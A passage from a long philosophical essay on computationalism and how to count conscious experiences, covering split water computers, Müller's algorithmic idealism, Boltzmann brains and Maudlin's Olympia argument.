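In an AND gate, two pipes face each other above a cup. If both are running, the streams collide and the water falls into the cup, which leads to the output. If only one is running, its stream shoots past the cup and drains away. Swapping the output and the drain makes an XOR gate, which gives 1 when exactly one pipe is running. If the output of an AND gate goes into an XOR gate together with a stream that is always on, the result is a NAND gate:

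| First input | Second input | AND | NAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

NAND gates are enough to build any digital circuit. A swimming pool supplies the water, and a valve that opens at regular intervals serves as the clock. If computationalism is true, a large enough computer of this kind could run Ann's mind.

Each gate is shaped like a flat drawing extended into depth. A thin sheet can therefore slide into the machine, parallel to the drawing, and divide the pool and every pipe and gate into a front half and a back half. The water keeps flowing on both sides. Each half of an AND gate is still an AND gate, and the same is true of every other part, so there are now two complete computers, both running Ann. Food colouring poured into the front one never reaches the back one. Pressing a button slides the sheet out again, and the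 two computers become one.

If every token of a computation has its own experience, the sheet doubles the amount of experience without adding any water. Someone could insert more sheets until the pipes became too narrow to work. Ten rounds of halving would produce 1,024 Anns. If Ann is in pain, the button multiplies the pain, and if she is happy, it might be wrong to take the sheets out. Mallah's looser test presumably gives the same numbers. Without the sheet, the water at the front and back mixes, so the halves couldn't start in different states and both run properly. The sheet makes this possible, so there are two independent implementations.

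If only the type of computation matters, the sheet makes no difference, since both halves perform the same computation. But suppose a single bit changes in the back half. If the smallest difference creates a second experience, flipping that bit creates one as suddenly as inserting the sheet did under the other view. If the difference must reach some threshold, the jump is still sudden, and proponents have to say where the threshold is. If the second experience appears gradually, only a fraction of it exists for a time, and it isn't clear which half supplies that fraction.

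Counting types also has an odd consequence for ethics. If three people were in slightly different kinds of pain, making their mental states identical would reduce the number of painful experiences from three to one, even if it made one person's pain a little worse.

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson think some physical theories avoid the problem, particularly those that identify consciousness with patterns of energy in a physical field. Slicing such a system would divide the energy, so each half would have less experience than the whole. Christiano wanted the same result when he supposed that splitting a thick computer makes no difference. But for a computationalist, a narrow stream represents a 1 just as well as a wide stream does, so it is hard to see why width should affect the amount of experience.

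### Theories in which copies count once

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is one theory that ignores exact copies. It is a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason about a universe that contains it, published in 2021 by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, its main author. An agent that follows the theory judges an outcome by which computations run in the universe and what results they give. These facts form a set, which can't contain the same item twice. If one water computer runs Ann's program, the set contains the fact that this program runs and gives a certain result. Inserting the sheet adds no new fact, so the agent has no reason to care about it.

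This avoids all the difficulties of counting implementations. The agent has to determine whether the universe runs Ann's program, but not whether it runs it once or 512 times. However, the theory as Kosoy first presented it also requires that running an additional computation never makes an outcome worse. An agent that follows it can't prefer a universe in which a program that suffers never runs. Most people would reject this, whatever they think about copies. Counting types doesn't require it, since one could count each type of suffering once and still want less of it.

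The larger difficulty is that exact copies rarely stay identical. Suppose a thousand computers run Ann in step, and each then shows her a different number. A theory that counts types goes from one experience to a thousand, although the amount of computation has not changed. Under such a theory, someone could multiply an experience just by making each copy slightly different.

### Between one copy and two

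Bostrom holds that two identical brains have two experiences, and he argues that the number of experiences can be fractional when a machine is only partly duplicated. In the water computer, for instance, the sheet might cover only half the gates, so that the streams keep separating and rejoining. Bostrom's approach allows this machine to have more than one Ann but fewer than two. As with his unreliable computer, the fraction describes how much experience there is, not how it feels.

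Fractions remove the sudden jump when the last gate is split. They also affect an argument for computationalism in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Chalmers argues that the person's experience would neither fade gradually nor vanish at a single replacement, so it must survive. Under Bostrom's distinction, the quantity of the experience could fall while its quality stays the same. The person would notice nothing, because the remaining experience would be as vivid as before at every stage.

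How to calculate the fraction is less clear. One could count the split gates or measure how easily the two halves could diverge. These methods can disagree, since splitting a few important gates might let the halves diverge more than splitting many unimportant ones. Mallah's count of independent implementations is always a whole number, so it would have to jump at some point, but it at least gives a definite answer.

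Bostrom observes that duplicate brains pose no physical puzzle. Two lumps of matter go through the same process, and the question is what mental properties to ascribe to them. Likewise, an engineer could describe every stream in the half-sliced computer without being able to say how many Anns there are.

### One run, many computations

All these methods assume that it makes sense to say a machine is running Ann's computation and not some other one. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, denies this. He begins with a circuit in which a bulb lights up only if someone presses two buttons at once. If "pressed" and "lit" mean true, the bulb shows whether both inputs are true, so the circuit computes AND. In an equally good reading of the circuit, "released" and "dark" mean true. The bulb is dark whenever at least one button is released, so the same circuit then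 computes OR.

He then proves a much stronger result. If a computer keeps its input in memory and has a clock that never returns to an earlier value, different inputs lead to histories that never share a state. Suppose someone runs a number-squaring program on 2. The computer passes through certain states and ends with 4. On input 3, it would have passed through other states and ended with 9. If we swap the labels of the two histories at every step, each state in the first history gets the name of the corresponding state in the second. Under the new labels, the computer has started with 3, followed the program correctly throughout, and ended with 9. It would also have followed the program correctly on every other input, so the relabelling passes the test that Putnam's rock failed.

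For a program with n bits of input, there are at least (2<sup>n</sup> − 2)! ways to relabel one given history as another. For three bits, the minimum is 6! = 720. Stoica concludes that a computer can't think of a particular number, because the same run is equally a thought about any other number. On this argument, a machine that has a mind has a great many minds that contradict one another.

To demonstrate this, Stoica wrote a program about two friends who want to share three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin equally. The program checks only one of the 64 ways to divide them, in which one friend gets everything, and finds a difference of 60 cents. He then applied a transformation to the final state for each of the other 63 divisions and got the correct difference every time, including for the fair division, in which one friend gets the 25-cent coin and a 5-cent coin. In his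 view, the machine had performed all 64 checks at once, 63 of them in encrypted form.

His formula suggests otherwise. To get the difference d′ for a new division from the old difference d, the transformation calculates

d + (d′ − d) = d′.

For the fair division, this is 60 + (0 − 60) = 0. The original result cancels out, and the transformation calculates the new one from the values of the coins. Stoica anticipates the objection that he is undoing and redoing the calculation. He replies that he applies the transformation in a single step, and that it does turn one result into the other. But that step still includes calculating d′, so the answer comes from the labels, as it did with the weighing scale.

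Mallah's limits seem to exclude most of these relabellings. In the squaring program, 4 is relabelled as 9 only by looking up which history the machine is in, so the physical quantities behind the new result would include the stored input. They would carry more information about the earlier values than the result alone does. Swapping AND and OR is different because it changes only the names of each part's two states. Ma and Kanai can accept both descriptions as correct. By their first condition, consciousness can't depend on a property that changes with the names, so it would have to depend on what the two descriptions have in common.

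Stoica rejects limits of this kind. He argues that no machine would be universal if its structure had to match the structure of the computation, because a universal machine can imitate others that are built quite differently. For example, a computer with a single long tape can simulate a two-dimensional grid. But Mallah allows a computation to have a structure that the hardware lacks if the machine's own rules create it, as they do when a program uses two numbers to find a square of the grid. A ban on arbitrary labels therefore needn't prevent one machine from simulating another.

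A machine may still carry out more than one computation under these limits, and Mallah accepts this. His test for independence applies only to implementations of the same computation, so it doesn't prevent one device from implementing two different minds. Nobody knows whether any real computer does this by accident, because there is no complete list of conscious computations.

Stoica's last argument is that if a brain implements a mind as a computation, it should also implement all the relabelled minds, most of which are full of contradictory memories or pure noise. A reader with a consistent view of the world would then have to be extraordinarily lucky, so Stoica concludes that human minds are not computations. The argument requires every relabelling to count equally. Under Tomasik's weights, a relabelling that needs a long list of exceptions has hardly any weight, and under Mallah's limits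 it usually has none. When equal weights led Marchal to white noise, he also gave them up and kept computationalism.

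## Replacing weights with chances of the next state: Müller's algorithmic idealism

Counting Ann's implementations requires deciding which machines are running her mind and how many separate runs there are. Müller's theory, algorithmic idealism, requires neither decision. It assigns a chance to each state that could follow Ann's present one. Dai had found nothing in UDASSA that linked one state to the next in this way.

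Müller introduces the theory with a story set in 2048. A dying patient has paid a company to scan their brain after death and run it in a simulated world. The patient asks the doctor whether they will really wake up there. The doctor replies that this isn't a real question, because all there is to know is that a human being exists now and a computer will run a program later. Müller thinks the question has an answer. He argues that someone who goes through such a procedure will experience something, so something must determine what they experience. But this assumes that the patient will have some experience, which is part of what they want to find out.

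### A mind and its next bit

Algorithmic idealism rests on two postulates. One is that a mind at a given moment is nothing more than its state x. The state includes everything the person observes and remembers, consciously or not, but no location in a physical world. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026), which Müller wrote with a philosopher who rejects the theory, summarizes the postulate as "You are an unembedded pattern." If two planets contain exact copies of Ann's brain, both brains represent her state, just as the fingers of either hand represent the number five, so she isn't on one particular planet and merely unsure which.

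The other postulate is that someone in state x has a definite chance P(y|x) of being in state y next, equal to the chance an ideal method of induction would assign to y given x. This chance is not a belief, since an insect about to crawl over the edge of a table has a large chance of experiencing a fall even if it cannot believe anything.

So far, the only worked-out version of the theory is the bit model in *Law without law*. Here a state is a finite string of bits, and a mind learns one bit at a time, so x turns into either x0 or x1. Let M(x) be the chance that a universal machine fed random bits will write an output that begins with x. The chance that the next bit is b is then

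P(b|x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

For example, suppose M(0110) is 4/32. Programs that go on to write a 1 contribute 2/32, programs that go on to write a 0 contribute 1/32, and programs that write nothing more contribute the remaining 1/32. A mind in state 0110 then has a 2/3 chance of moving to 01101 and a 1/3 chance of moving to 01100. These chances add up to 1 because each contribution is divided by 3/32, the total from programs that write another bit. No program counts towards both chances, whereas a dovetailer did in Standish's formula.

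Nobody has to run any of these programs. The machine appears only in the definition of the chances, and McQueen and Müller point out that mathematicians can also define the chances without one. So Müller doesn't need Marchal's assumption that the universe is large enough to run a dovetailer. Stoica's question of which mind a computer is really running doesn't affect the chances either, because they don't depend on what any computer does.

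The choice of universal machine is as much of a problem here as it was for Standish, since a suitable machine can give the next bit almost any chance. Müller responds by counting something as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. He compares this to the move from classical physics, which predicts what will happen, to quantum physics, which predicts only the probabilities. His theory predicts only what a whole family of probability distributions have in common. This is consistent, but it means that the theory predicts little about single events. For example, it doesn't determine the chance that Marchal's traveller arrives in Moscow if that chance is 1/2 on one machine and 9/11 on another.

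Another limitation is that minds in the bit model never forget, because each state contains all the earlier ones. Müller calls this unrealistic and is working on a replacement. In the assessment *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024, revised August 2026), Sienicki stresses that Müller's theorems are about the bit model and that a version with forgetting would need new proofs.

### How a world appears

If Ann has no place in a physical world, something else must explain why her experiences are orderly. The simplest case in *Law without law* is a mind that has only seen the bit 1. After n ones in a row, the chance that the next bit is 0 is roughly 1/n for most values of n, or about one in a million after a million ones. This is because a program that writes a million ones and then a 0 has to specify when to switch, which takes about 20 bits and divides its weight by about a million. Müller proves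 more generally that any regularity a computer can check will tend to continue once it has lasted long enough.

Most of the regularities in physics are statistical. Let μ be a rule that assigns a probability to each new bit, such as the laws of a simulated universe together with a locator for one mind. If a program can compute μ and the shortest one has K(μ) bits, then with a probability of at least

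2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>

Ann's chances will approach those μ assigns. She can then predict her experiences as if she were part of the process this program describes. The process starts in a simple state and develops according to short laws. Müller thinks this is why people who investigate their surroundings find physical laws and evidence of a big bang.

This is a better answer to the white rabbit problem than Marchal's, because it gives a reason why breaks in a pattern are unlikely, but it is incomplete. For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the theorem guarantees only a 2<sup>−1,000</sup> probability that a mind will end up there. The guaranteed probability is higher for simpler worlds, but Müller doesn't know whether a mind is certain to end up in some such world. Sienicki also notes that the mathematics shows that induction can learn any computable pattern, but doesn't show that our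 universe has one.

### When two people share a world

Suppose Ann is in an orderly world and meets Bob there. She can use its laws to work out the chance that she will see Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow. Müller calls this the third-person chance, P<sub>3rd</sub>. But in his theory, what Bob will see depends only on Bob's own state. The first-person chance that Bob will see the sunrise, P<sub>1st</sub>, is the algorithmic probability of his next bits given the bits he already has. The two chances are the same in ordinary physics, but they could differ in algorithmic idealism. Ann might then see Bob watch a sunrise even though his first-person chance of seeing it was almost zero.

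Müller's central theorem is that they converge. If z<sub>1</sub>…z<sub>n</sub> are the bits of Bob's state and y stands for the bits that come next, then

P<sub>3rd</sub>(y|z<sub>1</sub>…z<sub>n</sub>) − P<sub>1st</sub>(y|z<sub>1</sub>…z<sub>n</sub>) → 0 as n → ∞.

As Bob learns more, his own chances approach those that Ann assigns from outside. The laws of Ann's world give this convergence probability one.

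The theorem requires Bob's state to be long, because the result concerns what happens as n grows. It also requires Bob to survive and remember everything forever, so that a locator searching Ann's world for him finds a string that keeps growing and never loses a bit.

The proof relies on a result about prediction by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If a computable process produces a series of bits, a forecaster who doesn't know the process can use algorithmic probability to predict each next bit, and the forecasts will almost certainly become accurate. The process that produces Bob's bits in Ann's world is computable. Müller's postulate turns the forecast into a law, so Bob will probably experience what the forecaster would learn to predict.

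### Probabilistic zombies

When Bob's state is very simple, the two chances can be far apart. Suppose that the shortest program for his state has 50 bits, while the laws of Ann's world and the locator for Bob take 1,000 bits together. A program that simulates Ann's world and reads out Bob has a weight of at most 2<sup>−1,000</sup>. A program of little more than 50 bits can write out Bob's state and then continue in a completely different way, and it has a weight of about 2<sup>−50</sup>. The shorter program therefore has about

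2<sup>−50</sup> / 2<sup>−1,000</sup> = 2<sup>950</sup>

times as much influence on what Bob experiences next. Ann may be nearly certain that she will see Bob see the sunrise, but Bob's state contains too little information to single out her world, so her laws hardly affect his chances. What he should expect instead depends on the choice of machine, so the theory makes no prediction.

Müller calls the Bob whom Ann sees a "probabilistic zombie". He expects Bob to be one whenever Bob's state is far less complex than the world's laws plus the locator, or K(z) ≪ K(P<sub>3rd</sub>). He supports this rule with an argument like the one above, but presents it as a conjecture.

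An adult human shouldn't have this problem. If Bob's state contains a million bits that record years of life in Ann's world, the short programs that produce it will mostly simulate that world. Another program could simulate Ann's world up to now and then do something else, but it would have to specify the moment of the change. This again takes about 20 bits, so that program has about a millionth of the weight.

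Müller has renamed probabilistic zombies "changelings", after the creatures that demons in European folklore left in place of stolen babies. The word "zombie" is misleading because philosophers use it for a being that behaves like a person but has no experience, and probabilistic zombies are not like this. His example is a woman called Charlie who lives in a simulated world on someone's desk. The computer's owner places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. Charlie's state before the rabbit appears is the same as it would have been otherwise, so her chances of each next state are the same too, and she will almost certainly go on living in a world without the rabbit. The woman on the screen who stares at the rabbit is a very unlikely continuation of Charlie. She remembers Charlie's life as her own and differs from Charlie only in how likely anyone is to become her, and Müller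 sees no reason to think she is any less conscious than Charlie was.

### Death

The theorem's other condition fails when Bob dies. In an example from *Law without law*, a meteorite has a 99% chance of killing Bob in Ann's world and a 1% chance of missing him. If it hits, the locator has no more states of Bob to read. But the postulates require Bob to have a next state, so he can't experience the outcome that Ann will probably see.

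To apply the bit model's formula, suppose that programs that simulate Ann's world have nearly all the weight before the impact, and that rival programs have a millionth as much. The programs in which the meteorite hits write nothing more, so they drop out. The ones in which it misses still have 1% of the original weight, 10,000 times as much as the rivals. Bob should therefore be about 99.99% sure of seeing the meteorite miss. If there were no chance of a miss, the rivals would determine his future, and he would find himself in some other world.

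Müller calls this "subjective immortality", but he doesn't trust the details. Bob survives with all his memories because nobody in the bit model can forget anything. In a better model, the meteorite might erase most of Bob's memory, and his path through the possible states would start again. Müller therefore doubts that anyone could exploit the effect by risking death to experience only the outcomes in which they survive. Every state would still have a successor, but only because Müller postulates it, so the theory can't serve as evidence that anyone survives death.

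### Simulated minds

Müller applies the same reasoning to the worry that a powerful AI might simulate trillions of people to answer questions about them, and then kill them by ending the simulations. Suppose a computer is simulating Ann, who is happily eating lunch, and the program will soon put her through a painful medical procedure. The programmers can work out how likely the procedure is in the simulation, but whether Ann should expect the pain depends on P(y|x), where x is her state at lunch and y is her state during the procedure.

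Müller distinguishes closed simulations from open ones. A closed simulation receives no information from outside except any random bits it needs. While Ann's state is very simple, she is a probabilistic zombie, and we can learn little about what she will experience from what happens on the computer. After she has spent a long time in the simulation, its laws become the best explanation of her state. She should then expect to continue in the simulated world, and to feel the pain if the procedure is coming.

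But she should expect it even if nobody runs the program. Her chances depend on which programs could produce her state, and starting or stopping a computer doesn't change that. Müller says that a closed simulation is more like a film than a zoo. If someone switches it off, the picture on the screen disappears, but the simulated world is still the best explanation of Ann's state, so she will probably experience its next moment as though nothing had happened.

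In an open simulation, the programmers intervene regularly or talk to Ann. If they do this for long enough, her state will contain many traces of them. The shortest explanation of her state will then include the outside world as well as the program, and the programmers' decisions will affect the chances of her next state. The pink rabbit case was different because nothing in Charlie's past suggested that anyone would interfere. There is presumably no sharp boundary between the two kinds of simulation, and Müller thinks that a small amount of intervention may make no difference. He advises people who run simulations not to talk to the inhabitants, or to be nice to them if they do.

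He also concludes that running a closed simulation in which Ann suffers is ethically unproblematic, just as watching a documentary about a war doesn't harm the soldiers. This doesn't follow from the chances alone. Under Duplication, a second run of Ann's program doubles the amount of her experience without changing the chances of her next state. Someone who accepts Duplication can therefore agree with Müller about what Ann should expect and still hold that running the program adds suffering. Sienicki similarly points out that a law about which states are likely to come next doesn't determine what is harmful.

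Müller gives AfterMath's patient only a rule of thumb. The patient may well wake up in the simulated world if that world is simple enough, but is much less likely to wake up in a complicated paradise designed around their wishes. The patient may also not have needed to pay, since a simulated world exists mathematically whether or not AfterMath runs it.

He may be too pessimistic about the paradise. A program could simulate the ordinary universe, including the hospital and AfterMath's designers, and follow the patient's data from the brain to the company's computer. It then wouldn't have to describe the paradise from scratch. Following the data this way takes only a few more instructions than following the brain alone, and once the brain is gone, programs that read only the brain have no more data to output. If this is the patient's most likely route into the simulation, it matters a great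 deal whether AfterMath keeps its promise.

### Why 10<sup>90</sup> copies make no difference

Theories that count copies have trouble with Boltzmann brains, which form by chance. Müller imagines a universe with one Bob who grew up on a planet and 10<sup>90</sup> Boltzmann brains in the same state x. Bob on the planet will see an ordinary evening next, while the Boltzmann brains will see chaos and fall apart. If Bob is equally likely to be any of these copies, he should be practically certain that he is about to see chaos. Mallah's count would presumably give this result too, since each brain is a separate implementation.

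Müller replies that Bob is the state that all these bodies represent, not one of the bodies. So he can't wonder which of them he is, but he can ask what will happen next. The answer depends on how long a program must be to produce x followed by the ordinary evening, and how long it must be to produce x followed by the chaos.

A program that simulates the universe and follows the Bob on the planet is short. Müller considers two programs that follow a Boltzmann brain instead. One searches the universe haphazardly and reads out whatever mind it finds. This program is also short, but the mind it finds has only a minute chance of being in state x. The other searches specifically for x and will find it, but it has to contain a full description of x, which makes it enormously long. The program that follows the Bob on the planet therefore has far more weight than either.

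The number of brains cancels out, as the number of copies did in UDASSA, where a locator had to tell 1,024 copies of Ann apart by number. Here the number identifying each brain takes about 299 bits, which divides each program's weight by about 10<sup>90</sup>.

Kaarel's objection to Matolcsi also applies here. Besides Müller's two search programs, there could be a third that gets x from the Bob on the planet and then searches for a Boltzmann brain that matches. This program needs instructions for the search and has to specify when to switch. If each takes 20 bits, the chance of chaos is about 2<sup>−40</sup>, or one in a trillion, whether there are a thousand Boltzmann brains or 10<sup>90</sup>. Bob can still ignore this chance, but it is far larger than Müller's argument suggests.

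Some cosmologists reject theories that predict mostly Boltzmann brains, arguing that nobody could have good reason to believe them. In the physicist Sean Carroll's version of the argument, as McQueen and Müller describe it, such a theory implies that our memories of the evidence for it are probably false. If Müller's algorithmic idealism is right, this argument fails, because such a theory could be true and people could still trust their memories.

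Müller treats Bostrom's simulation argument in the same way. Even if simulated people vastly outnumber everyone else, induction still predicts that the Moon will stay where it is. Their number is no reason to expect the Moon to be replaced by a laughing face that announces it created the world.

### What a brain contains about its surroundings

Kelvin McQueen, Müller's opponent in the joint paper, believes in a physical world that exists independently of observers. One of his objections is that a Boltzmann brain's state may already contain signs of what is about to happen. Müller includes unconscious information in the state. In his own example, an insect's nervous system may register the edge of the table even if the insect is unaware of it. The outer layers of a Boltzmann brain could likewise contain signs of the radiation that is about to destroy it. An ideal forecaster would use these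 signs to predict chaos, so P(y|x) would be high for the outcome that Müller considers unlikely. McQueen adds that leaving such signs out of the state just to avoid this result would be ad hoc.

Müller answers that the parts of a highly disordered system contain almost no information about one another. For nearly all Boltzmann brains in a given state x, the surroundings have nothing to do with x, because no process shaped the brain to fit them. But when a brain is on a planet, its surroundings produced most of what it contains. This is a good reply to the objection because it holds for the unconscious part of the state as well as the conscious part, and Müller doesn't have to redefine the state.

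Müller is less convincing when he explains why chaos is unlikely. He says that if the next 100 bits are pure noise, no program can compress them, so the chance of getting that exact sequence is very small. But noise as a whole could be likely even if each particular pattern is unlikely, and the same is true of Standish's fire-breathing dragons. The better argument is that a program needs extra instructions to switch from an orderly world to noise. Müller seems to accept this when he adds that what matters is whether there is a short program for which both the present state and the next one are typical.

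McQueen's objection also leads to a problem Müller hasn't solved. Nobody knows their own complete state. Suppose Ann's conscious experience is compatible with two unconscious states. In one, chaos is very unlikely to follow, and in the other it is almost certain. Müller's theory gives her the chance of chaos in each case, but to form an expectation she also has to know how likely she is to be in each state. This requires a weight for present states, which is what Müller's theory was supposed to replace. The bit model could supply one, because it assigns a chance to reaching each state from the empty string. But this works only if minds never forget anything, a feature Müller wants to remove. McQueen and Müller agree that the step from chances to what a person should believe still needs work.

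### What the chances are chances of

McQueen's other objection concerns the meaning of P(y|x). If it is the chance that someone moves from x to y, there should be an account of who moves. He considers two possibilities and argues that neither works.

Perhaps there are selves in addition to states, and each self jumps from one state to another. Then if a relative's self makes an unlikely jump to a chaotic state while you are talking to them, it isn't clear who is left in front of you. If surgeons divided a patient's brain and put each half in a new body, the self would have a chance of about 1/2 of ending up in either body. The other body would have no self, though nobody could tell which body that was. There would also be a definite number of selves, but Müller's treatment of Boltzmann brains relies on there being no selves to count.

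The alternative is that a self is only a convenient name for a series of connected states, as the philosopher Derek Parfit thought. But McQueen argues that on Parfit's view the physical world connects the states, since they occur in a brain that persists through space and time. Müller's states have no place or time, and their contents don't put them in order either. Someone reading this sentence could next read on, read it again, or stop, and all of these possible next states exist as strings of bits. Saying that a self always follows the most likely path wouldn't solve the problem, because then nothing unlikely could ever happen to anyone.

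Müller replies that his theory contains states and chances but no selves. Suppose someone duplicates Alice, then duplicates each copy, and so on for n rounds. All 2<sup>n</sup> people at the end are equally conscious, so there are no empty bodies. Nothing in the world records which of them Alice became. P(y|x) gives the chances she should have expected before the first duplication. Müller adds that physicists use the probabilities of quantum theory successfully without agreeing on what they mean.

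The reply solves the problem of the empty bodies, but the comparison with quantum theory is weak. Physicists can repeat a measurement thousands of times, publish the frequencies and compare them with the predicted probabilities. After Alice's duplications, every result has occurred, and no outside observer can check how often "she" got each one. Müller acknowledges this difference and agrees that he needs to explain the chances more clearly.

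He also admits that some of the 2<sup>n</sup> people will have very untypical experiences and will reject his theory because of them. This doesn't worry him, because Alice is very unlikely to end up as one of these people. But this reply relies on the notion of chance that McQueen is asking about. Müller can coherently treat the chance as a basic law that needs no explanation, and he comes close to doing so when he calls the question of what happens to me next "irreducible". But the theorems give no reason to reject Adlam's view that rationality doesn't require any particular probabilities in such cases, because they all assume that Alice has such a chance.

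## Recordings, input-free programs and what might have happened

Müller's chances don't depend on what any machine does, but most computationalists think a mind needs a machine to run it. To avoid counting rocks and clocks as minds, they usually also require that the machine be set up to respond correctly to inputs it never receives, which makes Ann's experience depend on events that never happen.

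Standish shows why this is awkward by replacing "or" with "and" in Ann's program. If two stored values happen to be the same, the replacement doesn't change the states the machine goes through. Standish points out that computationalism leaves open whether the altered program gives Ann the same experience. Materialism, as he understands it, implies that it does, because it requires consciousness to "supervene" on physical activity, which means that an experience can't change unless the activity changes too. Speech, for example, supervenes on the movement of air molecules, because nobody can say "hi" instead of "hello" without moving the air differently.

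### Klara and Olympia

In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that three claims about consciousness can't all be true. The sufficiency claim, or computationalism, is that for any experience, such as a toothache, there is a program and a starting memory such that every machine running that program on that memory has the experience. The necessity claim is that a conscious machine must be performing some nontrivial computation, since otherwise computation would have little to do with consciousness. The supervenience claim is that two systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same experience, if any, during that period. Adding an object that has no effect on a system therefore couldn't start or stop a toothache.

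Maudlin asks how little a machine could do while still running a conscious program. His argument doesn't rely on the idea that some materials are too strange to be conscious. He allows that water pipes and beer cans might have toothaches, and that a machine that takes one step every thousand years might too.

He starts with Klara, a clockwork machine that runs the program for a toothache. Her memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. At each step she checks the level in one trough, fills it, drains it or leaves it alone, and moves to another. Since the program and the starting memory determine everything she will do, an engineer can work out which troughs she will visit and arrange them in that order. If she visits a trough twice, the engineer adds a second trough and connects the two with a pipe, so that they fill and drain together. A run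 of four steps might look like this:

| Step | Trough | What Klara finds | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Full | Drains it |
| 2 | 9 | Empty | Leaves it alone |
| 3 | 5, at its second location | Empty | Fills it |
| 4 | 2 | Full | Leaves it alone |

Klara now only moves from left to right, and a much simpler machine can do that. Maudlin replaces her with a mechanical arm that carries a hose along the row. At step 1 the arm knocks a rod that opens the drain, and at step 3 the hose fills the trough. At the other steps a barrier keeps the water out.

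The arm makes the same changes as Klara in the same order, but it would make them whatever the troughs contained. If trough 9 had been full, Klara might have gone somewhere else, while the arm would still have gone to trough 5. Maudlin concludes that the arm performs at most a trivial computation, so by the necessity claim it has no toothache.

He then adds the missing responses. He puts a float in each trough and latches it at the level where the water should be when the arm arrives, which is up at steps 1 and 4 and down at steps 2 and 3. The arm releases each latch as it passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float doesn't move. Otherwise the float rises or falls and pulls a chain, which removes a wooden block from the gears of a spare copy of Klara. The arm then stops, and the copy, which is already in exactly the state Klara would be in at that step, takes over. The four-step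 run needs five copies, one for each step and one to continue after the arm reaches the end.

Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia, after the mechanical woman in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*. Olympia does what the program requires whatever the troughs contain at the start, so by the sufficiency claim she has a toothache when she runs on the original memory. But during that run the spare Klaras don't move and their chains hang slack, so by the supervenience claim they can't make any difference to the toothache. The toothache must therefore come from the arm, which contradicts the necessity claim.

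It even seems possible to switch the toothache off without affecting anything that moves. Someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each spare Klara, without touching them. If a float released a Klara, the gears would jam, so Olympia could no longer respond correctly to other memories. Olympia still runs exactly as before on the original memory, but a computationalist who insists on correct counterfactuals must say that the toothache has gone. Or the chains could slowly rust until they would break if a float pulled them. On this view, the toothache would then stop during some run in which nothing unusual happened.

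One could object that the metal changes the physical process because it changes what would have happened under different conditions. Maudlin compares this to removing pins that the ball never goes near from a pinball table. The ball takes the same path for the same reasons, even though a different push would now send it along a different path than it would have with the pins in place.

Maudlin also applies the argument to brains. Suppose that perfect recordings show all of a patient's neurons firing in the same pattern on Monday and Tuesday, but that overnight the patient lost a connection that played no part in the firing on either day. He thinks we should infer that the patient had the same experience twice. A computationalist would have to allow that the patient might have been unconscious on Tuesday.

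Maudlin keeps the supervenience claim and rejects the sufficiency claim. He allows that a conscious system may need to have a certain program, but then the parts that support the program's counterfactuals must also be involved in the activity that produces the experience. He doesn't conclude that only biological brains can be conscious.

### Is Olympia computing?

In *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), Eric Barnes argues that the input to a computation must be an active cause of what the machine does, and that Olympia doesn't meet this condition. He can therefore accept Maudlin's three claims and deny that Olympia is running the program. But Olympia may meet this condition. When a latch opens above a full trough, the water holds the float up, which keeps the float from releasing a spare Klara. Whether this makes the water an active cause depends on whether preventing something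 counts as causing what happens instead.

Colin Klein, in *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), accepts that Olympia computes but argues that Olympia, unlike Klara, is an O-machine. An O-machine, or oracle machine, is Alan Turing's idea of a computer that can get answers in a single step from a source called an oracle, without working them out. Klein places Olympia in this class because the machine reproduces a series of changes that someone programmed in advance. He identifies a machine's basic operations by where someone could intervene in it, and by this test Olympia's differ from Klara's. He therefore rejects the assumption that a theory about ordinary computers must also apply to Olympia.

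This distinction is reasonable, but it means that correct counterfactuals are not enough, since Olympia has them. A computationalist who excludes Olympia also needs a rule about how the machine produces its states. Kanai and Ma's requirement that computational states be real causal divisions in the system might serve as that rule, though it brings computationalism closer to the causal view that Maudlin prefers.

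Finney questioned the necessity claim. He agreed that disabling the spare Klaras changes which computation Olympia performs, but he saw no proof that the new computation is unconscious, and thought it was probably conscious. This fits his theory of weight, in which a recording of Ann's brain has about as much weight as a live run.

### Filming a dream

The arm is essentially playing back a recording, because somebody has to work out Klara's steps before setting the latches. Marchal published an argument about an actual recording in 1988, a year before Maudlin's paper. It is the eighth step of his dovetailer argument, and he calls it the filmed graph argument, or the Movie Graph Argument in English.

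In *MGA 2* (2008), a message to the Everything List, Marchal imagines Alice, whose artificial brain consists of NOR gates, which output 1 only when both inputs are 0. She dreams that she is talking to a caterpillar on a mushroom. Marchal chose a dream because a sleeping person has almost no inputs or outputs. The position of the gates makes no difference to the computation, so he spreads them out on a flat surface. What carries the signals doesn't matter either, so he replaces the wires with laser beams and puts the network between two sheets of glass. When light falls on the line between two gates, a special fluid between the sheets sends a laser beam along it in the correct direction. Marchal has saved the state of the brain at the start of the dream, so Alice can have the same dream again.

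Someone films the network while Alice dreams, and later some of the gates break. If a projector shows the film on the network, at the right size and in time with the dream, its light triggers the beams that the broken gates fail to send. Since the beams light up as they did before, anyone who thinks that experience depends on physical activity should agree that Alice is still dreaming. But the film can also replace half the gates, or all of them, which leaves only a film of Alice's brain activity. Marchal asks whether a computationalist should believe that projecting this film produces a dream.

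Standish continues the argument from there. The broken network no longer affects anything, so one can remove it and keep the projector running. The lamp then has no causal role either, so one can switch it off, which leaves a strip of film moving through a projector. Since motion is relative, the film could instead stay still while an observer moves past it. The film would then be conscious only when somebody was moving past it, which is absurd. But removing the network also removes the laser beams, which changes the physical activity, so someone who accepts supervenience can say that the dream ends at that step.

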